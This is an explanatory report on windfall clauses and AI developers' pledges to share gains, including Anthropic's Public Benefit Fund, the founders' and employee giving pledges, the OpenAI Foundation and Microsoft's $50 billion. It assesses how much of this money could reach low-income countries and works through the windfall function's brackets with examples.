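# Windfall clauses and AI developers' pledges to share gains with low-income countries

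## What a windfall clause is and why AI gains might be shared

A windfall clause is an AI developer's advance commitment to donate a set share of its profits if they ever pass a very high threshold. Below the threshold, the developer owes little or nothing. The clause is one form of benefit sharing, a group of proposals for deliberately widening other countries' access to the gains from AI, whether through money, the use of AI systems or the means to build them. Some of these proposals are aimed at low-income countries, the poorest of the World Bank's four income groups, which are based on national income per person. A promise to share gains can fail because the donor does not pay or because the recipient cannot use what arrives, and these failures need different remedies.

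### From Bostrom's ceiling to a contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Windfall Clause* credits him with the first proposal. Bostrom wanted something that developers could accept early, without a formal agreement and without speeding up the technology. He suggested a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm following the principle could still keep profits for its shareholders up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year, and would share everything above that evenly among all of humanity. Bostrom thought that signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because managers and investors do not plan around profits that large, which are so unlikely.

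Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this passage into a proposed contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is a short conference paper, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the full report. The proposal differs from Bostrom's in two ways. A signatory gives a rising share of its profits rather than everything above a ceiling, so it always gains by earning more. The proposal also measures a windfall against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, with profits of 1 percent of GWP as a rough threshold.

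A firm adopting a windfall clause would voluntarily sign a binding contract now, while a windfall is still remote. The other party would be a "distributor", the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Each year the firm would compare its pre-tax profits with world output. While profits stayed ordinary, it would pay nothing. As they approached a windfall, it would pay a small sum, partly to test the procedure and partly so that it could not later argue that it never meant to be bound. Once profits passed the windfall threshold, it would pay a substantial part of each additional dollar of profit.

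The 2020 report is much less definite about who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the benefits to spread across countries, cultures and income levels, and they listed qualities that a distributor should have, such as effectiveness and political legitimacy, but they left the choice of mechanism for later work. Whether a low-income country gained anything from a company signing the clause would therefore depend on the distributor's rules.

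O'Keefe and colleagues expect that signing a windfall clause would earn a firm goodwill from customers, make hiring easier and reduce the risk that governments will tax or expropriate it. On hiring, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Engineers whom several rich employers want seem unlikely to accept a discount anywhere near that large in return for a promise about an improbable future.

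A tax is the obvious alternative, and in the 2019 paper O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it might be better overall. But they argue that a windfall clause needs the consent of a firm rather than a political majority, and that it can send money across borders, whereas a tax mostly benefits the citizens of the state that collects it. The second advantage matters more for poor countries, because the large AI developers pay little tax there.

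### Money, access and resources

A windfall clause shares money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists two other things that can be shared: access to finished AI systems and the resources for building them.

Money can come from a company's profits, from a government that taxes AI firms and raises its aid budget, or from a public fund that owns shares in those firms and pays out the dividends. Its advantage is that recipients can spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI. The difficulties depend on who receives it. If donors pay individuals directly, as proposals for a global dividend suggest, they decide how resources move inside someone else's country. Donors have to worry about transparency and political interference when they pay governments instead.

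Sharing access means letting people use a system cheaply or free, through an application, a programming interface that lets other software call the model, or a model that anyone may download. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues estimate was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A lower price would still not help the third of the world's population that lacks reliable internet access.

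The resources for building AI are computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. Each is worth little without the others, so a government with many chips but no engineers would gain little from them. Resources are also what leading states are least willing to share, because the same chips can be used in a weapons programme, and the United States already restricts their export. But of the three, only resources could enable a recipient country to develop AI itself.

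### Gifts and investments

Some of what developers and governments offer poorer countries is ordinary business. Dennis and colleagues point out that streaming and software companies already charge less in some countries because they earn more that way. An AI developer that sells below cost to win users may have the same aim over a longer period. Export finance also brings in revenue for the exporter, while the buyer gets a useful tool. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help countries buy access to American AI technology. When a foreign company builds a data centre, the host country receives rent and payment for electricity, which stay much the same however valuable the AI becomes, and the profit on the chips and models goes to their owners abroad.

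Two questions help distinguish a gift from an investment: who holds the claim on future returns, and would the transfer have happened without the pledge? Aid evaluators call the second test additionality. A developer makes a gift when it gives up profit, keeps no claim on the recipient and does something it would not otherwise have done. A commercial deal may do a country more good than a gift. Mobile phones, for example, spread through sub-Saharan Africa largely as a business. But a developer that counts sales and loans as gifts under its pledge overstates what it has given up.

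### The case for sharing across borders

The most familiar reason is development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues note that 590 million still will in 2030 at the current rate of improvement. A dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and the argument for sharing grows stronger as the donor grows richer. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider an extreme case in which 5 percent of world output is enough to pay every person on earth $40,000 a year. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take only about six doublings. They argue that in such a world it matters a great deal that a very rich state gives something, but little whether it gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its output.

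However, deliberate sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and the price of using the leading models was falling quickly. This is a serious objection to programmes that subsidise access, but a weaker one to sharing money, because a country can use AI everywhere without owning any of it.

A second reason is self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. A government that runs its hospitals or tax offices on foreign AI has little say over how those systems change, and the supplier's government could use the dependence to extract concessions. Sharing resources might reduce this dependence, but it might also increase it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a donor can withdraw promised resources after the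 recipient has planned around them, or require the recipient to use only the donor's cloud services.

Governments of leading AI states can also share benefits out of self-interest, to win allies, open markets for their companies, secure help with export controls, or draw other countries into common safety rules by making access conditional on compliance. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the security risks, is a precedent. Sharing out of self-interest has the advantage of not depending on generosity, but it directs benefits to countries that are useful to the donor, which need not be the poorest. It also invites coercion. Some forms of sharing could even work against the donor's interests. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which a transfer of technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so tempts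 the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

The last argument is that people are owed a share of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the move to superintelligent AI would carry some risk of catastrophe for everyone alive, including people who never agreed to it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the gains if things turn out well. They argue more generally that those who impose a risk on others should compensate them in advance, at least where full compensation afterwards would be impossible.

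They also caution that innovators bring strangers benefits as well as risks, and that a rule charging them for the risks without crediting them for the benefits could discourage experiments that society wants. If everyone bears the risk alike, citizens of rich countries have the same claim as everyone else, so the argument supports an equal payment per head more than special help for low-income countries. A related argument for sharing is that people everywhere wrote the text from which AI systems learn. But most of that text is in English, so dividing the gains by contribution would favour countries that are already rich.

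### Whether poor countries would gain by default

Development institutions disagree sharply about how AI will affect poor countries if its developers don't pledge to share their gains. The World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report* calls AI a lifeline that developing countries should grasp before they lose the chance. The United Nations Development Programme expects a new era of rising inequality between countries, after the gap narrowed for fifty years.

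Part of the pessimism comes from the history of industrialisation, in which countries have often grown rich by selling goods made with cheap labour, beginning with clothing and simple manufactures. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an argument that new technology makes this harder in two ways. It favours skilled work, which poor countries have little of, and modern supply chains give producers less room to use low-paid workers in place of machines and components. If automation also puts many people in rich countries out of work, they will buy fewer imports.

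Trade theory gives a less expected answer, that AI could bring average wages in rich and poor countries together. The Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard tool of economists for about a century, explains trade by what each country has in abundance. If the North has many skilled workers and the South many unskilled ones, trade in the model equalises the prices of goods and, in turn, the wage for each kind of worker. The North is then richer only because more of its people are skilled and skilled work pays more. If AI could replace skilled workers perfectly and in unlimited supply, skilled wages would fall, while unskilled wages would rise because unskilled labour is needed alongside skilled labour and would become relatively scarce. In the limit, the skill premium vanishes and average wages in North and South converge.

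Wages are only part of income, though. Somebody owns the models, chips and data centres, and collects much of what skilled workers used to earn. If "AI rent" stands for that income, then per head of population

North–South income ratio = (Northern wage + Northern AI rent) ÷ (Southern wage + Southern AI rent)

In a 2026 calculation that gives the North 80 percent of AI rents, wages in the North and South converge but incomes diverge. To keep the ratio of Northern to Southern incomes from rising, the South would have to own about two-thirds of all AI rents. The figure is so high because most of the world's people live in the South, so any sum it receives is divided among more people. The South now holds a low single-digit share of AI capital. In this model, the South still grows, but more slowly than the North.

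The model makes strong assumptions. It attributes the whole income gap between countries to skills, which probably account for about half of it. AI might also make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, which would raise the skill premium. Alonso, Berg and colleagues modelled robots that replace unskilled workers in 2022 and found that rich and poor countries diverge. The result also depends on how much AI suppliers compete. If competition pushes the price of AI close to the cost of the electricity, users everywhere get the surplus and little rent is left for owners.

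The windfall clause pays only if some firm keeps enormous profits. If ownership is the main source of inequality, the money would come from the profits behind that inequality. But the clause would pay nothing if AI were cheap and profits thin, and whether poor countries kept up would then depend on how well they could use the technology.

Optimists answer that question with the mobile phone. Few adults in sub-Saharan Africa ever had a landline, yet about half of them had mobile phones within two decades, and by one estimate the mobile-money service M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty. There are several reasons to doubt that AI will repeat this:

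- About 600 million people in the region have no electricity. Some 60 percent of the population live within range of mobile broadband and do not use it, and for the poorest fifth an entry-level internet device costs about a month's income.
- AI so far helps most with office work, and in low-income countries about 57 percent of workers are in agriculture, against 3 percent in high-income countries.
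- Often the missing thing is not information. A program that detects breast cancer early does little where patients cannot get chemotherapy or radiotherapy.

M-Pesa succeeded because it removed the obstacle that was holding people back, and AI will sometimes do the same. Where radiologists are scarce, a tool that lets each of them read more scans is worth more than it would be in a rich country. A very useful technology may also attract investment in the things it needs, though electricity still has not reached everyone after 140 years. Early use of AI is uneven. Anthropic finds that use of its Claude models is about 4.6 times what would be expected from population in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria. On this evidence, low-income countries seem more likely to benefit late and only a little than to end up worse off.

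### How large the low-income group is

The low-income group is smaller than the phrase "developing countries" suggests. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), 11 percent of 218 economies (about two dozen) now count as low-income, down from 30 percent of a shorter list in 1987. Most are in sub-Saharan Africa. The list for the year to June 2026, reproduced in ASPNR's *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries*, also included Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen and North Korea.

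A country can leave the World Bank's list of low-income countries because of a statistical revision. Togo left in July 2026 mainly because a census lowered its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised its estimated income per person. Under a pledge that defined its beneficiaries by that list, Togo would have lost its eligibility that month.

Low-income countries had 767 million people in 2025, and just over half of their population lived on less than $3 a day in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Low income* data page. All low- and middle-income countries together have 6.79 billion people, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026). Only about one in nine of these people live in low-income countries, so a donor could fully keep a promise to "low- and middle-income countries" while reaching almost nobody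 in the poorest ones.

Output per person in low-income countries was $837 in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Low Income Countries* (2026). Multiplied by their population, that gives a combined economy of about $643 billion, less than 1 percent of world output even using Bostrom and colleagues' 2017 figure of $81 trillion. A single firm at the 2020 report's windfall threshold would make more profit in a year than all low-income countries produce together.

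Official development assistance, which is government aid as defined by OECD rules, equaled 7 percent of the output of the 26 economies then in the low-income group in 2022. The World Bank described this as the lowest share in 21 years, according to *Global aid to 26 low-income economies falls to 21-year low*, a report by the Ghanaian broadcaster Class FM. At the same ratio, aid would be about $45 billion a year based on 2025 output, but the ratio had been falling, so the true sum may be lower. Donor governments also show little willingness to give more. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income, according to Dennis and colleagues.

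O'Keefe and colleagues give an example set in 2060 in which one firm owes $488 billion, in 2010 dollars, for a single year. No distributor would send all of that to low-income countries, but even a tenth would exceed the estimated total aid they receive now. Their economies will presumably be larger by 2060.

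## Reading the pledges AI developers have made

None of the main pledges AI developers had made by December 2026 is a windfall clause. Most are pledges of shares rather than profits, and none depends on a company's profits reaching 1 percent of world output. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so that threshold would now be about $1.2 trillion in annual profit. Anthropic had $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It would owe almost nothing under a windfall clause today, but shares have value as soon as someone will buy them.

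The table compares these pledges, as of December 2026, by who owes the gift, what it consists of, when it falls due, who receives it, and whether the giver can withdraw it. It values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives as the closing price on 23 November, the third day of trading after the company first sold shares to the public.

| Pledge | Who owes it | What it consists of | When it falls due | Who receives it | Can the giver withdraw it? |
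|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, through a company it owns | 846.8 million shares, about $74 billion; the board may add more | No timetable | Undecided: nonprofits or "specific populations" | Anthropic controls the fund and has yet to publish its rules |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Seven individuals | 80% of their shares, about $118 billion | No deadline; limits on selling last up to a year | Undecided | Yes |
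| Anthropic employee match | Anthropic, once an employee gives | One or three shares for each share given, about $49 billion on pledges so far | Mostly from spring 2027 | Charities that employees choose | It lapses if the employee does not give |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, a nonprofit | It owns 26% of OpenAI, about $130 billion in October 2025, and has committed $1 billion to grantmaking | No timetable for the stake | The foundation decides | It already owns the shares; it can change its grant plans |
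| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Nobody yet | Returns on a stake in AI-driven growth | Only if somebody creates the fund | Individuals, country unspecified | It is only a proposal |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | $50 billion of investment | By 2030 | "Lower-income countries" | It is a statement of plans |
| Elon Musk | Musk himself | Some shares in SpaceX | No date | Unspecified | It is a public remark |

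The table does not cover Google's and Meta's own giving, or any health or education projects that developers run with individual African governments, so these companies may have made pledges that it does not list.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the flotation. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and let its board add more as the company's value grows. The prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a flotation, then recorded the transfer. Mint gives the exact number as 846,840,960 shares, slightly less than 5 percent of the company after the flotation.

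This pledge has therefore gone further than most, since Anthropic has set aside particular shares. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the shares have only moved from a parent company to its subsidiary. Nobody outside Anthropic will gain anything until the fund gives away shares or cash raised from them. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Boston 25 News that the money might come from selling shares or, later, from dividends. Anthropic has not announced when either would begin.

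The $74 billion is more than a tenth of what all low-income countries together produce in a year. Divided among their 767 million people, it comes to a one-time sum of about $97 each.

Anthropic has not said that any of the fund's money will go to low-income countries. It writes that it might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and its one example is workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* cites International Monetary Fund research in which AI augments, downgrades or eliminates about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and as many as 60 percent in advanced economies. In low-income countries, most people work in agriculture. A fund for workers whose jobs are disrupted by AI would probably spend most of its money in places where wages are already high.

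### A company instead of a foundation

American law requires a private foundation to distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment every year and to file public tax returns. An LLC has neither duty, so the Public Benefit Fund can pay out nothing for as long as Anthropic likes. A foundation with $74 billion would have to distribute at least $3.7 billion a year, or just under $5 for each person in low-income countries.

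Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. It argues that AI is changing quickly and may disrupt work on a scale that calls for "bolder approaches" than the $200 million it has already committed to studying and addressing the problem. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. Anthropic gets no tax deduction for putting shares into the LLC, only for later moving them to a public charity, so it has at least one financial reason not to keep them in the LLC forever.

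The argument for flexibility is reasonable, but weaker for poor countries than for rich ones. GiveDirectly, an American charity, already sends cash to poor households with no conditions attached, so charitable status doesn't prevent an organization from paying people in extreme poverty. An LLC is more useful to a donor who wants to pay people who aren't poor, such as office workers who have lost their jobs. Anthropic could also keep the flexibility of its LLC and still publish a minimum yearly payout, or reserve a share of the fund for low-income countries.

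Outside observers have mostly objected to how much Anthropic leaves to its own discretion:

- Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was "playing games". He accused it of seeking public favour while it kept control and resisted disclosure.
- Mittendorf described the commitment as an intention to do something later rather than an act now. He also sees a "gray area" when an LLC makes payments that are not traditional charitable gifts, because it is then harder to tell how the public benefits.
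- Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but found it too abstract to discuss. He advised Anthropic to support effective nonprofits that already exist, and to avoid the arrogance of earlier technology founders who assumed that success in business had made them wise about giving.

Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, described the same trade-off more neutrally in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), saying that decisions stay with the company and transparency is voluntary.

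Marcus is right about control. His complaint about disclosure is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because the prospectus now gives the fund's shareholding, and Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's governance rules and a report on its own public benefit. But Anthropic will decide what goes into that report. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could pursue that purpose without giving any money away, and experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its success.

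### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's seven founders have made a separate, personal pledge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set it out in a January 2026 essay, in which he worried about wealth becoming so concentrated that it would "break society". The prospectus repeats the pledge, saying that the founders have each promised "to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropic causes, as quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

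The same document describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. The pledges have no legal force, and the founders have yet to settle the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua describes the passage in the same terms, and Mint also calls the pledges non-binding.

A founder could keep the promise to "dedicate" shares and still leave charities waiting for the money. The founders may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. The holder of a donor-advised fund donates money at once and recommends later which charities should get it, with no annual payout requirement. A founder could move 80 percent of his shares into such a fund, truthfully announce that he had dedicated them, and leave them there for decades.

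The pledge's value depends on Anthropic's share price. Sataua valued it at $79.4 billion, or about $11 billion per founder, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. Three weeks later, the Associated Press used the flotation price of $83 a share and put it at $112 billion, in a story on the website of the Florida broadcaster WFTV. The founders had not promised any more in between. The later figure is about right, since the shareholdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists from the amended prospectus add up to 1.7 billion shares, and 80 percent of them at $83 is $113 billion. Each founder also planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the flotation, but this hardly changes the total because it is less than 2 percent of an average founder's holding.

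A lock-up, the period after a flotation in which insiders may not sell, stops the founders from selling most of their shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It may end sooner, after the results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders can sell some shares after about 180 days. A founder who has given little by the end of 2027 will not have broken a pledge that has no deadline, but by then the lock-up will no longer be a reason for waiting.

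The founders can give away most of their shares without losing much power, so they lack one common motive for delay. Each can give away 98 percent of his or her shares and still take part in the vote that controls most shareholder decisions. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", although he expects the sense of peril around AI to make AI donors act with more urgency.

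### Matching what employees give

Anthropic's promise to its employees has attracted less attention, but it is probably the hardest of the three for the company to take back. About half the staff take part. For each share an employee gives to charity, Anthropic adds three shares for longer-serving staff or one for newer staff. These ratios come from plan documents filed with the prospectus. Anthropic has also reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations on pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising a report by the technology news site TechCrunch.

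TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion. That match would be 2.3 times the employees' pledges. If every pledge is matched at one of the two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to employees who qualify for the higher rate.

Anthropic owes nothing, however, until employees donate their shares. If an employee on the higher matching rate keeps a pledged share, charities lose that share and the three Anthropic would have added. The company's voting rules give staff another reason to pledge. According to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees receive special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

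Little of this money can move before spring 2027, because most employees face their own lock-up of up to 180 days. Some of it will then sit in donor-advised funds, which Anthropic offers through outside providers such as Daffy. Daffy's chief executive expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did, though his company sells the accounts that would hold the money.

### Adding up Anthropic's promises

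Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching programme together dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to public purposes. The published figures add up to slightly less. The fund holds about 850 million shares, the founders have pledged about 1.36 billion, and TechCrunch estimates that employees' gifts and the match come to about 800 million. The total is about 3 billion shares, or 17 percent of the 18 billion implied by the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at flotation. The difference may be due to employees pledging more than TechCrunch estimates. The founders' pledges make up about 45 percent of the 3 billion shares, and the founders can legally revoke them.

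The pledges are all in one company's stock, and each $1 change in the share price changes their combined value by about $3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, which reduced the value of the pledges by about $72 billion, nearly as much as the Public Benefit Fund is worth. Canelakes recalculated TechCrunch's widely quoted estimate of $156 billion, which excludes the founders, and found that it had fallen by $12 billion within days.

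Until a pledge names a recipient and a date, nobody who might receive the money can prepare for it. A finance ministry in a low-income country, for example, could not include it in a budget.

### OpenAI's foundation and its proposed public fund

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and can appoint its board. Unlike Anthropic's fund, which the company controls, the foundation controls OpenAI. It already owns its shares, so it has something to give without waiting for an executive to keep a promise.

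Olson values its stake at about $130 billion, based on the company's current valuation. AFP gives the same figure but dates it to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, in October 2025. AFP's figure implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion then, so the stake may be worth much more now. Even $130 billion is more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

The foundation gives away much less than its stake is worth. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to building up its grantmaking, which is less than 1 percent of the stake. A $130 billion endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would give $6.5 billion annually. The foundation may have good reasons to start slowly, since large grants need staff and plans, and selling a lot of stock in an unlisted company is difficult. But the foundation's size is a poor guide to how much any country will receive. As the Associated Press describes it,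 the $1 billion commitment doesn't specify any countries either.

OpenAI's other idea, a Public Wealth Fund it proposed in April 2026, would need somebody else to act. The fund would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they have money in financial markets. This resembles the global dividend, a regular payment to everyone in the world that some writers have proposed, but only if "people" includes foreigners. The Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News does not specify whose citizens the fund would pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed sharing equity in AI companies with American lawmakers of both parties, which suggests that he has the American public in mind. Legislators who create a national fund also usually want it to pay their own voters. Low-income countries should expect nothing from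 the fund unless OpenAI or a government writes foreigners into the plan.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, has been even vaguer. In October 2026 he repeated a pledge to donate some shares in his own company. He also recommended that Anthropic give its shares "directly to the public", but did not say which public he meant.

### Microsoft's $50 billion

Only Microsoft's pledge is explicitly directed at poorer countries. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the company said it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to help bring AI to lower-income countries. Brad Smith, its president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, warned that unequal access to AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as unequal access to electricity had.

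In *Microsoft pledges $50 billion to tackle AI inequality*, Ziady reports that the money will help to build data centres and extend internet access, among other things. She doesn't say how much of it Microsoft will give away and how much it will spend on assets it will own. A data centre that Microsoft owns isn't a gift, even if it is useful to the host country. Most of the sum is probably investment in Microsoft's own business. The company calls it investment, and data centres, the first use Ziady mentions, are its largest area of spending elsewhere.

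The announcement also leaves it unclear how much of the money is additional to what Microsoft would have spent anyway. A company already "on track" to invest a sum had presumably planned some of that investment before it made the pledge. The amount is also not large for Microsoft. It comes to $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, while Microsoft put roughly $80 billion into data centres in the previous year, more than half of it in the United States. A firm looking for new customers in growing markets might spend an eighth as much in poorer countries for commercial reasons alone.

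"Lower-income countries" is a loose description, too. Smith and Crampton use the term "Global South", which includes India, Brazil and other countries well above the World Bank's low-income line. If Microsoft divided the $50 billion evenly per person across all low- and middle-income countries, about $5.6 billion would go to low-income countries. Their real share is likely to be smaller, because data centres need reliable electricity and paying customers. Internet access could do more for the poorest countries, since only about 36 percent of Africans had broadband in 2022, but the benefit depends on how much of the $50 billion Microsoft spends on it.

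### Who is likely to receive the money

No pledge in the table commits a share to low-income countries as the World Bank defines them. The Anthropic fund, the founders, the OpenAI Foundation and Musk have left open who will benefit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came closest to a global promise in May 2026, when she told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to support efforts to share the prosperity from AI with people everywhere. She did not give an amount.

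The gifts Anthropic has specified so far are small and mostly have other aims. In November it pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and a local charity. It has separately committed $200 million for the labour market. Another $150 million pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free credits for using Claude. For 400 hosts, the grants would total about $4 million. The credits also introduce possible future customers to Anthropic's product. Anthropic acknowledges that its discounts for nonprofits have both public benefit and "for-profit value", and therefore keeps them outside the fund.

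Political pressure may also keep some of the money in the United States. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

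Still, effective altruism may do more for low-income countries than any of the formal terms. Its followers have long favoured global health, because a dollar helps more where people are poorest, though they also give to animal welfare and AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the staff's giving will go to organisations connected with the movement or with AI safety research.

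Some money is already being given this way. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder formed by Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell is a grantmaker that mainly supports health programmes in poor countries, and Coefficient Giving said it expected "considerably more future funding" for such work.

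Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If a tenth of that reached low-income countries, it would add about 8 percent to the estimated $45 billion they receive in aid each year. The actual amount depends on the private choices of several thousand employees and a few founders, none of whom has made a commitment to a low-income country.

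## Setting the trigger and the amount

A pledge needs a trigger that makes the donor owe money and a rule for how much it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues combine the two in one formula, the windfall function. Each year the firm divides its profit by gross world product, and the result determines how much of that profit it gives away.

### How the windfall function works

The function resembles an income tax with brackets. The table shows O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates. The dollar amounts assume the 2025 GWP of $118 trillion, a World Bank figure that Mint quotes.

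| Profit as a share of GWP | The same profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

A higher rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A firm that earns one dollar more than $1.18 trillion gives 20 cents of that dollar and still gives only 1 percent of the bracket below. If P is the firm's profit and G is GWP, it owes:

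- nothing, if P is below 0.1% of G;
- 0.01 × (P − 0.001G), if P is between 0.1% and 1% of G;
- 0.00009G + 0.20 × (P − 0.01G), if P is between 1% and 10% of G;
- 0.01809G + 0.50 × (P − 0.10G), if P is above 10% of G.

The terms 0.00009G and 0.01809G are the amounts the firm owes on the lower brackets. Profit means income before income tax, taken from consolidated accounts, which combine a company with its subsidiaries. The contract would name a body, such as the World Bank, whose estimate of GWP both sides accept.

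O'Keefe and colleagues derived the function from six requirements:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether the firm has paid what it owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy in the year of payment, because a profit that looks enormous now may look ordinary later.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to matter for the problems that the clause is meant to address.
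- Pre-windfall commitment: the firm pays small sums as it approaches a windfall.
- Incentive alignment: the firm always keeps more by earning more, and its total bill never jumps.
- Competitiveness: a firm that signs can still invest enough to keep up with rivals that have not.

The 1 percent rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20 percent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, so a firm in that bracket would in effect pay a second tax. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that any firm will reach the 50 percent bracket, because even with a 20 percent profit margin it would need half of all the revenue in the world.

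Tying the thresholds to world output has a drawback for recipients. The 1 percent threshold has risen from about $810 billion in 2017 to $1.18 trillion, partly because of inflation. If AI doubled world output, a developer would need twice the profit before it owed the 20 percent rate. Payments also depend on how concentrated profits are in one firm, so an AI boom that enriched many companies equally might produce none.

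### What two firms would owe

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm with large enough profits to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product (GWP), which would be $71 billion today. If the most profitable technology company now earns a round $200 billion before tax, it would owe 1 percent of the $82 billion above the lowest threshold, or $820 million. The exact profit makes little difference, because each additional $10 billion adds only $100 million. Unless the contract forbids it, a company that already gives 1 percent of its profits to charity could count those donations toward the $820 million, and recipients would gain nothing.

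The second firm is an imagined developer that earns 5 percent of GWP, or $5.9 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $118 billion;
- 1 percent of the next $1.062 trillion, which is $10.6 billion;
- 20 percent of the remaining $4.72 trillion, which is $944 billion.

The firm would owe about $955 billion in total, or 16 percent of its profit. Almost all of that comes from the 20 percent bracket. A firm exactly at the windfall threshold would owe $10.6 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit.

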